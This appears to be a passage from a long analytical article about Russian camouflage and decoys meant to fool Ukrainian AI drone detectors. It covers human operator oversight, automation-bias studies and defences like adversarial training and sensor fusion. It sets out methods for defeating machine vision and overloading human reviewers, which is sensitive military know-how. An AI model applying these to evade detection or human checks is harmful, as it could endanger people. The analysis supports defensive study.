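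Stripes also make a truck much easier for people to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that the paint lowers the chance that software spots a truck from 80% to 40%, but raises the chance that a person watching the video spots it from 30% to 60%. If each passing drone relies on either software or a person to search, the paint helps only when more than 43% of them use software. Newdick points out that such paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, either directly or through a camera.

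#### How long would a pattern last?

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", but doesn't estimate it in days. Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again. For attacks on military AI in general, Zhang and colleagues roughly estimate that developing a response takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. The time needed to notice the attack varies widely and depends partly on luck.

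A drone filming at 30 frames a second records 5,400 images in three minutes. But a model would learn little about other trucks if every image showed the same truck on the same road, so Ukraine would need to film many different trucks. Its engineers could also add stripes to simulated trucks without waiting for more footage.

Retraining a detector can almost entirely remove the effect of a known trick. In RAND's radar test, Zhang and colleagues added simulated metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images, which cut a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, its average precision rose to 56%. But they retrained it against only one trick, and a truck crew can create a new pattern with a few tins of paint.

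An old pattern could become worse than no pattern at all. Newdick notes that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), warned that a system trained too aggressively on a pattern might flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle. Such false alarms could harm civilians.

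Russia may already be changing its designs. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls came after the stripes, but Newdick's pictures of both appeared within days of each other, so the two designs could be the work of different painters.

No one seems to have published hit rates for striped and ordinary trucks. De Cubber said that patterns missing from a drone's training data would "certainly" affect its detector, but he was reasoning from how detectors work rather than from a test. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that Russia kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but wouldn't discuss specifics. Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) states the effect as fact in its title, but the page comes from Humphreys's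 own laboratory and relies on the same remarks to RFE/RL, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia had apparently tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of parked bombers. Some missiles find their target by comparing a camera image with a stored one, and tyres might make the two harder to match.

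The best-known support for this explanation comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirming Russia's purpose. The Defense Post more cautiously calls this the likely aim, and Xataka On's *Russia has been camouflaging some of its fighters and bombers with tires* notes that Russia hasn't explained the practice.

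Moore's remark is better evidence about software than about Russian intentions. An official in her position may well have known of tests on vision models, but the quoted remarks include no model name, error rate or example of a missile that missed. The tyres don't hide a bomber from people, who could identify a Tu-95 under them in a satellite photograph.

The tyres have some practical advantages over striped paint. An attacker's camera views mainly the top of a parked bomber, so a crew can change much of the image without covering the whole aircraft. They can also rearrange the tyres easily. A conspicuous disguise does little harm on an airfield the enemy has already located, though it could give away a truck on a quiet road.

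### Mannequins by the road

In November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of mannequins in military gear at improvised positions beside roads in Russian-occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) explains that they imitate the small teams that Russia posts along supply routes to shoot down drones. The channel's analysts said the mannequins were "likely" meant to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own. The next day, Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) covered the story with pictures credited to the same channel, so the two reports are not independent sightings.

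Stripes make sense mainly as a trick against machines, because they attract human attention. A mannequin soldier could be meant to fool a detector, a tired drone operator or both, and nothing about it shows which. It might also just make a road look too well defended to attack. The reports don't mention any drone striking or avoiding a mannequin.

Russia still sets out decoys for human observers. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons placed in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden. This exploits an operator's tendency to stop looking after finding something. Software that scans every frame would keep looking, but the people who act on its reports might still stop after the first find.

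### Why is battlefield evidence so hard to read?

Photographs and video are good evidence that Russia used stripes, tyres and mannequins. Bloggers, journalists and outside experts have only inferred that Russia meant to fool AI, though the inference is plausible. None of the reports documents a drone or missile that failed because of one of these tricks.

A striped truck may escape a drone for reasons unrelated to its paint. The drone may have had a human pilot, lost its radio link or gone after another vehicle. If Russia paints the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, they may suffer heavier losses than ordinary trucks even if the paint works. If the painted trucks also carry jammers or travel at night, the paint will seem more effective than it is.

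Even a fair comparison would take a lot of trips. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the loss rates per trip for plain and painted trucks, a standard formula gives the number of trips needed in each group:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that 2% of trips by plain trucks end in a loss and that paint halves this to 1%. Someone would have to assign the paint at random and count about 2,300 trips by painted trucks and as many by plain ones. If Ukraine retrained its software halfway through, the count would combine results against two different versions of the software.

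Published footage can't show how often these tricks work, because armies choose what to release. A video of a burning striped truck proves that the paint failed once, but drones that failed to detect such trucks leave nothing to publish. Decoys are subject to the same bias. An army can publish a picture of a dummy it has recognised, but if it is still fooled, it counts the dummy as a destroyed weapon. The public therefore hears disproportionately about decoys that the enemy recognised.

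The footage may also be fake. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip that a Russian military blogger posted in November 2026, supposedly showing an artillery strike in Druzhkivka. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, considers the clip AI-doctored.

Both sides have reasons to mislead. Russia gains if its drivers feel safer, or if Ukrainian engineers spend weeks on a pattern that never worked. Ukraine gains by making its drones seem unstoppable, but if the paint is useless, Ukraine gains even more by letting Russia keep using it. Companies that sell drones or decoys, including Maurin's, also have an interest in the answer. Maurin hypothesizes that a false signature may work during a "window of first exposure", before the enemy has trained on confirmed examples.

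The fake radio call at Pokrovsk is better evidence than most because Maurin's side could watch the enemy react. Russia rarely gets such feedback on its painted trucks. Ukraine could more easily measure the effect of the stripes by running recorded drone footage of striped trucks through its detectors and counting the misses, but publishing the results would show Russia which patterns to keep.

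## Does a human in the loop resist the same tricks?

Ukraine says that a human operator authorises every strike by its Hornet drones. The operator might recognise a truck whose painted stripes confuse the drone's software, but only if the truck appears on the screen. If the software decides what to show, paint that fools the software also keeps the operator from seeing the truck.

### What does the person see?

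A human in the loop must approve each action, such as a strike, before the machine takes it. A human on the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can stop it. These terms describe the person's authority, but not what the person sees. An operator who can refuse a strike may be looking at live video, a cropped picture of the proposed target, or only a label and a confidence score.

| The person's job | Usual view | Finding a target the software missed | Rejecting a decoy the software flagged |
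|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the software's proposals | Only what the software has flagged | Almost impossible | Possible if the difference is visible |
| Watching the raw feed | Everything the camera records | Possible while attention lasts | Possible if the difference is visible |
| Supervising many systems | Alerts, with brief looks at each feed | Unlikely | Possible only before the machine acts |

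Armies have a strong incentive to move people away from the raw feed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that American units using the Maven Smart System matched an Iraq War targeting cell of over 2,000 support staff with only 20 people. Twenty people can't watch everything that 2,000 once handled, so they have to rely on software to choose what they look at.

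### A target that never reaches the operator

If a detector finds 90% of an enemy's trucks, and an operator who sees only its alerts confirms 95% of the real ones, together they find 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the trucks. Suppose the enemy then paints the trucks in a pattern that cuts the detector's rate to 30%. The operator is as good as before, but the two now find only 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%. An operator who never made a mistake would raise this to just 30%.

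An operator who also watches the raw feed can recover some of the loss. If *d* is the share of trucks the software detects, *c* the share of those that the operator confirms, and *r* the share of the remaining trucks that the operator spots unaided, then

$$\Pr(\text{found}) = d\,c + (1-d)\,r$$

If the operator only approves alerts, *r* is zero. If the operator can also spot half of the trucks that the software misses, the total rises from 28.5% to 63.5%. If one person watches several feeds, and the chance of spotting a truck falls in proportion to the time spent on each, the total drops to about 37% with four feeds and 32% with ten. Tiredness and long stretches of empty road would reduce the total further, although bright stripes might make the trucks easier for a person to spot.

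### A decoy that the operator has to reject

The operator has a better chance against a decoy, because the software puts it on the screen. Suppose the software flags 80% of an enemy's dummy rocket launchers as real, and the operator wrongly accepts 40% of those. The army then strikes 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% of the dummies instead of 80%. If trust in the software raises the operator's acceptance rate to 70%, the army strikes 56% of them, so the check still helps but prevents only half as many strikes on dummies.

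Telling operators to be more sceptical would reduce these mistakes at the cost of some real targets. Assume that the operator accepts 95% of the real launchers that the software flags and 40% of the dummies. In the simple version of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.9. Holding the sensitivity there and moving only the operator's threshold gives these results:

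| Operator | Flagged real launchers accepted | Flagged dummies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 73% | 10% |
| As in the example | 95% | 40% |
| Trusting | 99% | 70% |

The trusting operator accepts 4 percentage points more of the real launchers and 30 points more of the dummies. Real operators may do worse, because someone who trusts the software may also look less carefully, which lowers sensitivity as well as the threshold.

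### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, such as to strike a dummy. It can also cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as when a painted truck drives past.

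In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries changed their minds when identifying aircraft. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

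In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated rate after AI advice was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI, 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got every practice round right.

However, most of the participants could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice, so changing an answer isn't clear evidence of bias. People also followed a supposedly well-tested human analyst slightly more often than a well-tested AI system, which suggests they were deferring to advice in general.

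Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and education. The cadets scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public. Across all trials, including those in which the AI advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after accounting for differences such as practice scores.

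Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the cadets took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They also responded to evidence about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was supposedly well tested, and about equally often whether it was an AI or a human.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. According to the paper, the figure covers only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. Yet 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce 1,560 such trials in total even if no one's first answer had matched the advice, and the paper's count for the public is 1,592. That count therefore seems to include people who already agreed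 with the advice and had no answer to change. The same problem would make the rates of following wrong advice too low, because people who had already chosen the wrong answer couldn't switch to it.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like their own work, while many of the nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the answer. The survey covers explainable AI rather than weapons, so its results should be applied here with care. An analyst whose mistake could kill someone has more reason than those volunteers to check the system's answer.

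The analyst may also have more reason to trust the machine than participants in the aircraft experiments did, since the advice there was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An enemy could therefore benefit from leaving a detector alone for months and saving a trick for when it matters.

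### What does time pressure change?

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid the aircraft better. Because both conditions changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of haste more directly. It asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The AI estimates improved their overall accuracy, but experts also replaced correct answers with wrong ones after seeing a wrong AI estimate, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger, because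 rushed experts moved further towards the AI's number.

Researchers can measure that movement as the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An analyst who counts 40 vehicles in a satellite picture, sees that the software counted 60, and settles on 50 has given the software's count a weight of 0.5. This is sensible if the advice is honest and independent, because averaging two estimates tends to cancel out their errors. But an enemy who could raise the software's count by 20 would raise the analyst's final estimate by 10 without deceiving the analyst's eyes. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and more when time was short. More experienced experts relied on it less.

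Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research is split on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, with one study finding more reliance and another finding less. A rushed person may ignore advice they have no time to read.

### A confident wrong answer

Wrong advice seems to do more harm when the machine is confident. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, using deepfakes, videos in which software has swapped or altered a person's face. They recruited 304 people, most of whom watched 20 short videos. After each video, participants rated how likely it was to be fake, saw the estimate of a detector that had beaten 2,115 others in a competition, and could then revise their answer.

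On 50 videos taken from that competition, seeing the detector's estimates raised people's accuracy from 66% to 73%. The detector alone scored 80%, so a typical participant would have done better by copying it. On the ten videos where the detector was wrong or undecided, its estimates lowered people's scores only slightly on average.

The results were very different for two deepfakes, one of Kim Jong Un and one of Vladimir Putin, which the detector rated as only 2% and 8% likely to be fake. After people saw these estimates, the share who recognised the Kim video as fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share who recognised the Putin video as fake fell from 70% to 55%. Across the experiment, people spent a median of 22 seconds on their first answer and only 3 seconds deciding whether to revise it, too little time to rewatch a ten-second video.

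These were the detector's own mistakes, and nobody in the experiment was trying to exploit people's trust in it. But a person reading a verdict can't tell whether a confident error is accidental or caused by an attacker. An attacker who could cause such errors might therefore mislead many viewers who would have been right by themselves.

The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence for a human check, because the people and the detector mostly failed on different videos. Groh and colleagues averaged the recruited participants' independent answers for each of the 50 videos. This "crowd" was right on 76% of them, and so wrong or undecided on 12, while the detector was wrong or undecided on 10. If their errors were unrelated, both would be expected to fail on about 2.4 videos. Both failed on 2, of which one was extremely blurry and the other had strong glare on the speaker's glasses.

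Whether people or machines are better at detecting fakes depends on the material. *Is this real?* reports that people did no better than chance at recognising faked photographs of faces, while an algorithm was excellent at it. With faked videos, people beat a different algorithm, perhaps because they could use movement. In *Warning* (2023), people misjudged about a quarter of speech recordings. Automated detectors were perfect on familiar kinds of recording, but on unfamiliar ones they often labelled genuine speech as fake and did worse than guessing. People may therefore be most useful when an enemy does something that the machine's training data did not include. These results are for particular detectors, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

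### Noticing that someone has altered a picture

An operator might also protect a system by noticing signs of tampering. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested this by showing 330 people photographs of birds. Each person saw ten originals and four attacked versions of each, with pixel values changed by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255.

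People almost always missed the smallest changes but recognised the largest ones over 80% of the time. The smallest changes were still enough to cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 74% to less than 1%. The participants had seen examples beforehand and knew they were looking for tampering, so an operator searching a road for trucks would probably notice less.

But someone who overlooks the change to the photograph still sees the right bird, and can disagree if the machine labels it as something else. This kind of tampering succeeds when the person reads the label without looking at the picture, or never receives the picture because the software found nothing in it.

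By contrast, Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that a person can easily detect a disguise such as stripes on a truck, so an operator who can see the truck needs no special skill.

### When the machine acts unless someone stops it

In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles and friendly aircraft killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Human errors and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed.

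The Patriot accidents show that people supervising a weapon can fail to stop it after a wrong identification, even when the lives at stake are on their own side. No enemy had deceived the Patriot, so the accidents are not evidence of how well it resists decoys or false signals. But if an enemy caused a similar error on purpose, the same supervisors would have to catch it.

Overruling the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Giving people more authority over a machine helps only if their judgement is better than the machine's at that moment.

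An enemy can also overload the operator. If one operator is responsible for six drones, and each drone flags an object every two minutes, checking each object for 15 seconds takes 45 minutes of every hour. If the enemy scatters enough dummies to double the number of flags, each hour's flags would take 90 minutes to check, so the operator could check at most two-thirds of them. The table uses the earlier rates, in which software flags 90% of real launchers and 80% of dummies, and the operator accepts 95% of the flagged launchers and 40% of the flagged dummies.

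| Situation | Real launchers struck | Dummies struck |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks every flag | 86% | 32% |
| Overloaded, and each strike needs approval | 57% | 21% |
| Overloaded, and strikes proceed unless stopped | 87% | 48% |

When an operator must approve each strike, the dummies protect the real launchers by using up the operator's time, even if the operator recognises most of them. When strikes proceed by default, the launchers lose this protection, but the attacker wastes more weapons. An army that switches from approval to supervision to keep up with the flagged targets therefore misses fewer launchers but strikes more false targets, which may include civilian vehicles as well as dummies.

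### Who approves a Hornet strike?

In most public accounts of Ukraine's Hornet drone, a person approves the targets its software proposes. Khomenko, in *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, relays a report by the German newspaper BILD that the software highlights objects automatically and an operator approves selected targets before the strike. The operator stays in contact with the drone through the Starlink satellite network. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* adds that operators can confirm or adjust a proposed target.

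Another Euromaidan Press article, *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026), gives a different impression. It describes AI on board the Hornet that spots targets and steers the drone to a strike by itself. Both descriptions could be accurate if an operator chooses the target and the drone then flies the final approach alone, which is how RFE/RL describes the sequence. Different units may also use the drone differently.

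RFE/RL says this arrangement could allow one operator to oversee several drones, but doesn't report how many operators do so. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news report *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах*, from 24 Канал, put launches at more than 10,000 in three months, or about 110 a day. With enough crews, Ukraine could manage that many launches without overloading anyone, but a crew with several drones over a busy road could still have more objects to check than it can handle.

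The Hornet sends video back to its operators. An operator who watches it continuously might notice a striped truck that the software missed, but one who waits for the software to highlight something would not. Neither Khomenko nor RFE/RL reports how closely operators watch the video or how often they reject a proposed target, so it is unclear how many painted trucks escape notice, even if a person authorises every strike as promised.

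Russia can weaken human control of drones by jamming them, without deceiving anyone. Euromaidan Press reports that more Ukrainian units are using AI-assisted drones that depend less on people because jamming can interrupt the signals of drones that pilots control directly. If jamming cuts the link before an operator has approved a target, the drone has to either abandon the strike or carry it out without approval.

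### When does the person make a difference?

The best argument for a human check is that the enemy must fool two observers with one object. The person and the software rely on partly different cues, and the enemy can rehearse only against a copy of the software. If their errors are unrelated, a trick that fools the software is no more likely than any other to fool the person. Many computed patterns also cause errors that hardly anyone looking at the object would accept, such as labelling a toy turtle a rifle. One alert operator may also be enough to expose a trick to a whole army, because a single report of a striped truck shows engineers what their detector is missing.

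A skeptic of human checks could accept all of this and still object that it assumes a person with a clear picture, enough time and some reason to disagree. Operators have the least time to check each alert during a large attack, when alerts are most numerous. An operator whose machine has been right for months has little reason to doubt it when the enemy tries something new. If the person and the software depend on the same sensor, as on a ship with a spoofed position display, even a careful operator may have no independent evidence. On this view, human approval can also do harm by making an army more willing to rely on software that nobody is really checking.

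Whether a human reviewer helps depends on the arrangement and the trick. People can catch a machine's errors if they see the original picture, know the task well enough to judge it themselves, have time to do so, and face a deception that is visible to people. Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's result also helps. People add little if they see only the software's selections or labels, have more alerts than they can examine, or receive the same false signal as the software. Some decoys fool even a careful operator with a good view, because a camera can't show whether a foam drone contains a warhead.

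An army that knows how its opponent uses human operators can choose its deception accordingly. It can use striped paint against operators who wait for alerts, but ordinary netting, or dummies that look right on camera, would work better against operators who watch the video.

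## Which defences help machines, people and mixed teams?

The targeted army can adapt too, by changing how it trains its detector, adding sensors, or dividing the work differently between its analysts and its software. Each defence stops only some tricks, and several protect the software without helping the analysts.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training builds the attacker's search into the training of the model. For each batch of pictures, the program first looks for the permitted changes that raise the loss most, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed pictures:

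$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner search makes training take about four times as much computation as usual when it uses three steps per picture, as it did for the four models that Reznik and colleagues compared with people.

Those models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The table gives their accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs, unaltered and under two attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. The first attack takes 100 small steps along the gradient. The second, AutoAttack, is a standard set of attacks, and a photograph counts as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

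| Model | Unaltered | 100-step attack | AutoAttack | Correct answers that AutoAttack overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 22% |

Adversarial training clearly works against this attack. The ordinary bird classifier in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment fell from 74% accuracy to less than 1% under changes a quarter as large. But even Swin-L's error rate nearly doubles under attack, from 20.3% to 37.7%. The accuracies measured under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them. Reznik and colleagues chose their other models from the February 2025 ranking on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such tests, and newer models may score higher.

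These scores are weak evidence of how well a model resists painted patterns. A white stripe on a dark green truck can change a pixel value by 200 levels, 50 times the cap, while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The training never included such changes, so the model may or may not resist them. Developers could train on patches and painted vehicles instead, but they would have to guess which patterns the enemy will use. KataGo's developer had the same problem with rings. The program learned to handle the ones it had trained on but lost to variants.

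Ford's group found that adversarial training can also reduce accuracy in haze or low contrast. It does not directly help a human analyst and may make the analyst's job harder, because the attacks that misled people in experiments by Gaziv's group were computed on robust models.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness means proving that, for a particular picture, no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Testing can only show that the attacks somebody tried have failed.

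In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out how large that limit is for a method called randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and answers with the commonest label. If a share *p* of noisy copies, more than half, gets that label, then no change smaller than *R* can alter the answer, where

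$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Earlier, this expression gave the distance to the nearest error behind a flat surface. Here it holds for a surface of any shape, because the majority vote creates a new, smoother classifier. The software has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, preset chance of being wrong.

The certificate covers only very small changes. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 99%, *R* is 1.16, which is the overall size of the change when each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, for an overall change of √3, or 1.73. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even that change, let alone a patch. Cohen's group certified correct answers for 49% of test photographs at a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image generator to remove the noise before classifying.

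A different certificate does cover patches. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal published in 2022, blanks out parts of the picture with a set of masks. Wherever a patch up to a given size appears, at least one mask covers it. If the classifier gives the same correct label under every pair of masks, no such patch can change the final answer. For a square patch covering 2% of the picture, they certified 62.1% of test photographs, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ones. The method offers little protection against stripes painted along the whole length of a truck, because masks large enough to cover them would also cover the truck.

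A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If a model classifies an ordinary tank as a bus, it may have a valid certificate for "bus". The proof also doesn't apply to a dummy, which changes the scene itself. Classifying thousands of noisy copies of every frame is also demanding for a cheap drone's computer.

### Several signatures at once

Paint affects sensors that record reflected light. Newdick points out that the patterns on Russian trucks may not affect infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. At those wavelengths, a camera mostly records heat the truck gives off, and most paints give off heat about equally well whatever their colour, though white stripes may stay a little cooler in the sun. To fool a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar together, a dummy truck needs the right shape, a warm engine and a metallic echo.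 A second viewpoint makes this harder, because the shape then has to be right from two sides.

R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence against the Luftwaffe, argued in a 1957 article on practical jokes and physics that it may be better to develop two or three independent means of detection than to spend the same effort on perfecting one. His argument covered deceiving people as well as instruments. Telephone hoaxes are easy, he wrote, because the hoaxer has no appearance to fake. Strips of metal foil dropped from bombers worked best when the defenders had only radar, all of it on one frequency. The hardest naval mines to trick went off only when they sensed a ship's magnetism, sound and water pressure together, and a decoy that imitates all three has to be very like a ship.

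How much this helps depends on how the army combines the sensors. Suppose a trick defeats any one sensor 30% of the time, and the sensors fail independently:

| Rule for reporting a target | Hidden vehicle missed | Decoy accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 30% | 30% |
| Either sensor finds one | 9% | 51% |
| Both sensors find one | 51% | 9% |

Requiring the two sensors to agree helps against decoys but makes hiding easier, and accepting a report from either one has the opposite effect. An army short of missiles might therefore require agreement, while one that fears an ambush might accept either report. An army could also send conflicting reports to a person, but in this example the sensors would disagree 42% of the time under attack, so reviewing those reports would take a lot of time.

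Fused systems also fail in ways the table doesn't cover. A neural network that takes in data from several sensors may learn to rely mainly on one of them. Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues showed this in 2023 with models that detect objects for self-driving cars by combining a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They attacked only the camera images, yet compromised all six fused models they tested. In one case, average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues attacked both sensors at once by computing unusual shapes for objects such as traffic cones, because changing an object's shape alters both the laser reflections and the camera image. Cruder methods could also work, such as jamming the radar or laying smoke in front of the camera, which would leave the system with one sensor. If two drones use satellite navigation to match up what they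 see, a false position can make two real sightings of one tank look like sightings of two different tanks.

A second channel helps people in the same way, as when a ship's captain looks at the shore, but only if the deceiver doesn't control it. German intelligence heard about the invented army opposite Calais from spies and radio traffic, but the Allies controlled both, so each made the other more convincing. The US Army's deception manual calls this Jones' dilemma: more sources make a deception harder, but those the deceiver manipulates make it more believable.

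### Retraining a model, briefing a person

Once an army discovers a trick, it can warn its analysts in one sentence, such as "Some Russian trucks now have white stripes." Updating a detector usually takes new pictures, labels, training and tests, and then somebody has to install the new version on every drone. The update then improves every copy, whereas each analyst, and anyone who later replaces them, has to hear the warning and remember it.

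Whether updating the model or briefing analysts works better depends on how long the enemy keeps using the trick. Suppose the trick fools both observers 60% of the time at first, and 10% of the time once they have adapted. The new model arrives after 10 days. The briefing goes out after one day, but only 80% of analysts take it in, so the trick then fools people 20% of the time on average. Over the first 30 days, it fools the model 27% of the time and people 21%. Over 90 days, it fools the model 16% of the time and people 20%. The two averages are equal on day 46. That would happen sooner if analysts forgot the briefing, but never if the enemy repainted every month.

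Newdick raises the worry that programmers could spend a lot of time on each dazzle paint pattern and gain little from it once the next one arrives. Newdick cites Schuyler Moore, the official who described how tyres confuse vision models, on this point.

Briefing works against stripes, which anyone can see, but not against decoy drones that look just like armed ones. Some errors persist even in people who know about the trick, as they did in Leo Blodgett's volunteers. A warning may also only lower the analyst's threshold for reporting a truck, so that they catch more striped trucks but also report more striped awnings as trucks.

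The difference between retraining a model and briefing a person may be shrinking. Some newer models accept written instructions with a picture, so an operator could in principle warn the model in a sentence too. There seems to be no published test of this against painted vehicles. A model that takes written instructions is also vulnerable to the misleading signs that Burbano's group used, so the enemy may be able to instruct it as well.

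### Arranging the team

Some of the most promising defences change what people do without changing the model. One is to have analysts judge a picture before they see the model's classification, which should limit automation bias. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before relying on AI advice, including asking for their own answer first, with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, but participants most disliked the designs that were most effective, so tired analysts might look for ways round them.

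Answering first is not enough if the analyst can then revise the answer, as the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment did. A stricter method is to keep the first answer on record and send disagreements to a third person, as many breast-screening programmes do when two radiologists read the same scan. This takes about twice the work or more, which may be acceptable before a missile strike but not for every frame of drone video.

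To catch misses, the army also has to send people a sample of the scenes in which the software found nothing. Suppose the software passes 100,000 scenes a day as empty, and 50 of them contain a painted truck. An analyst checks 1,000 at random and spots 70% of the trucks in them. The analyst will find only about one truck in every 143 that the software missed, which is useless for stopping trucks. But the chance of finding at least one is

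$$1 - (1 - 0.0005 \times 0.7)^{1000} \approx 30\%$$

on the first day and 91% within a week. At five seconds a scene, this costs less than an hour and a half a day, and each find gives the engineers a picture to train on. Sampling works as an alarm that the software has a blind spot.

The analyst would see mostly empty roads, and people miss targets most often when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe's group found a partial remedy in 2007. Short bursts of practice in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer, kept people from raising their threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. Airports use a related method, inserting pictures of false weapons among the X-rays of real luggage.

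Another option is to run two detectors with different weaknesses. The evidence on transfer is encouraging, since the car camouflage by Lou's group and the pictures by Reznik and colleagues both caused errors in some models but not others. But an attacker who knows about both detectors can compute a pattern against both. In 2017 Warren He and colleagues combined several weak defences and found that an attacker who accounted for the combination could still beat it with small changes. A second model also needs computing power and, as with a second sensor, designers must decide what to do when the two disagree.

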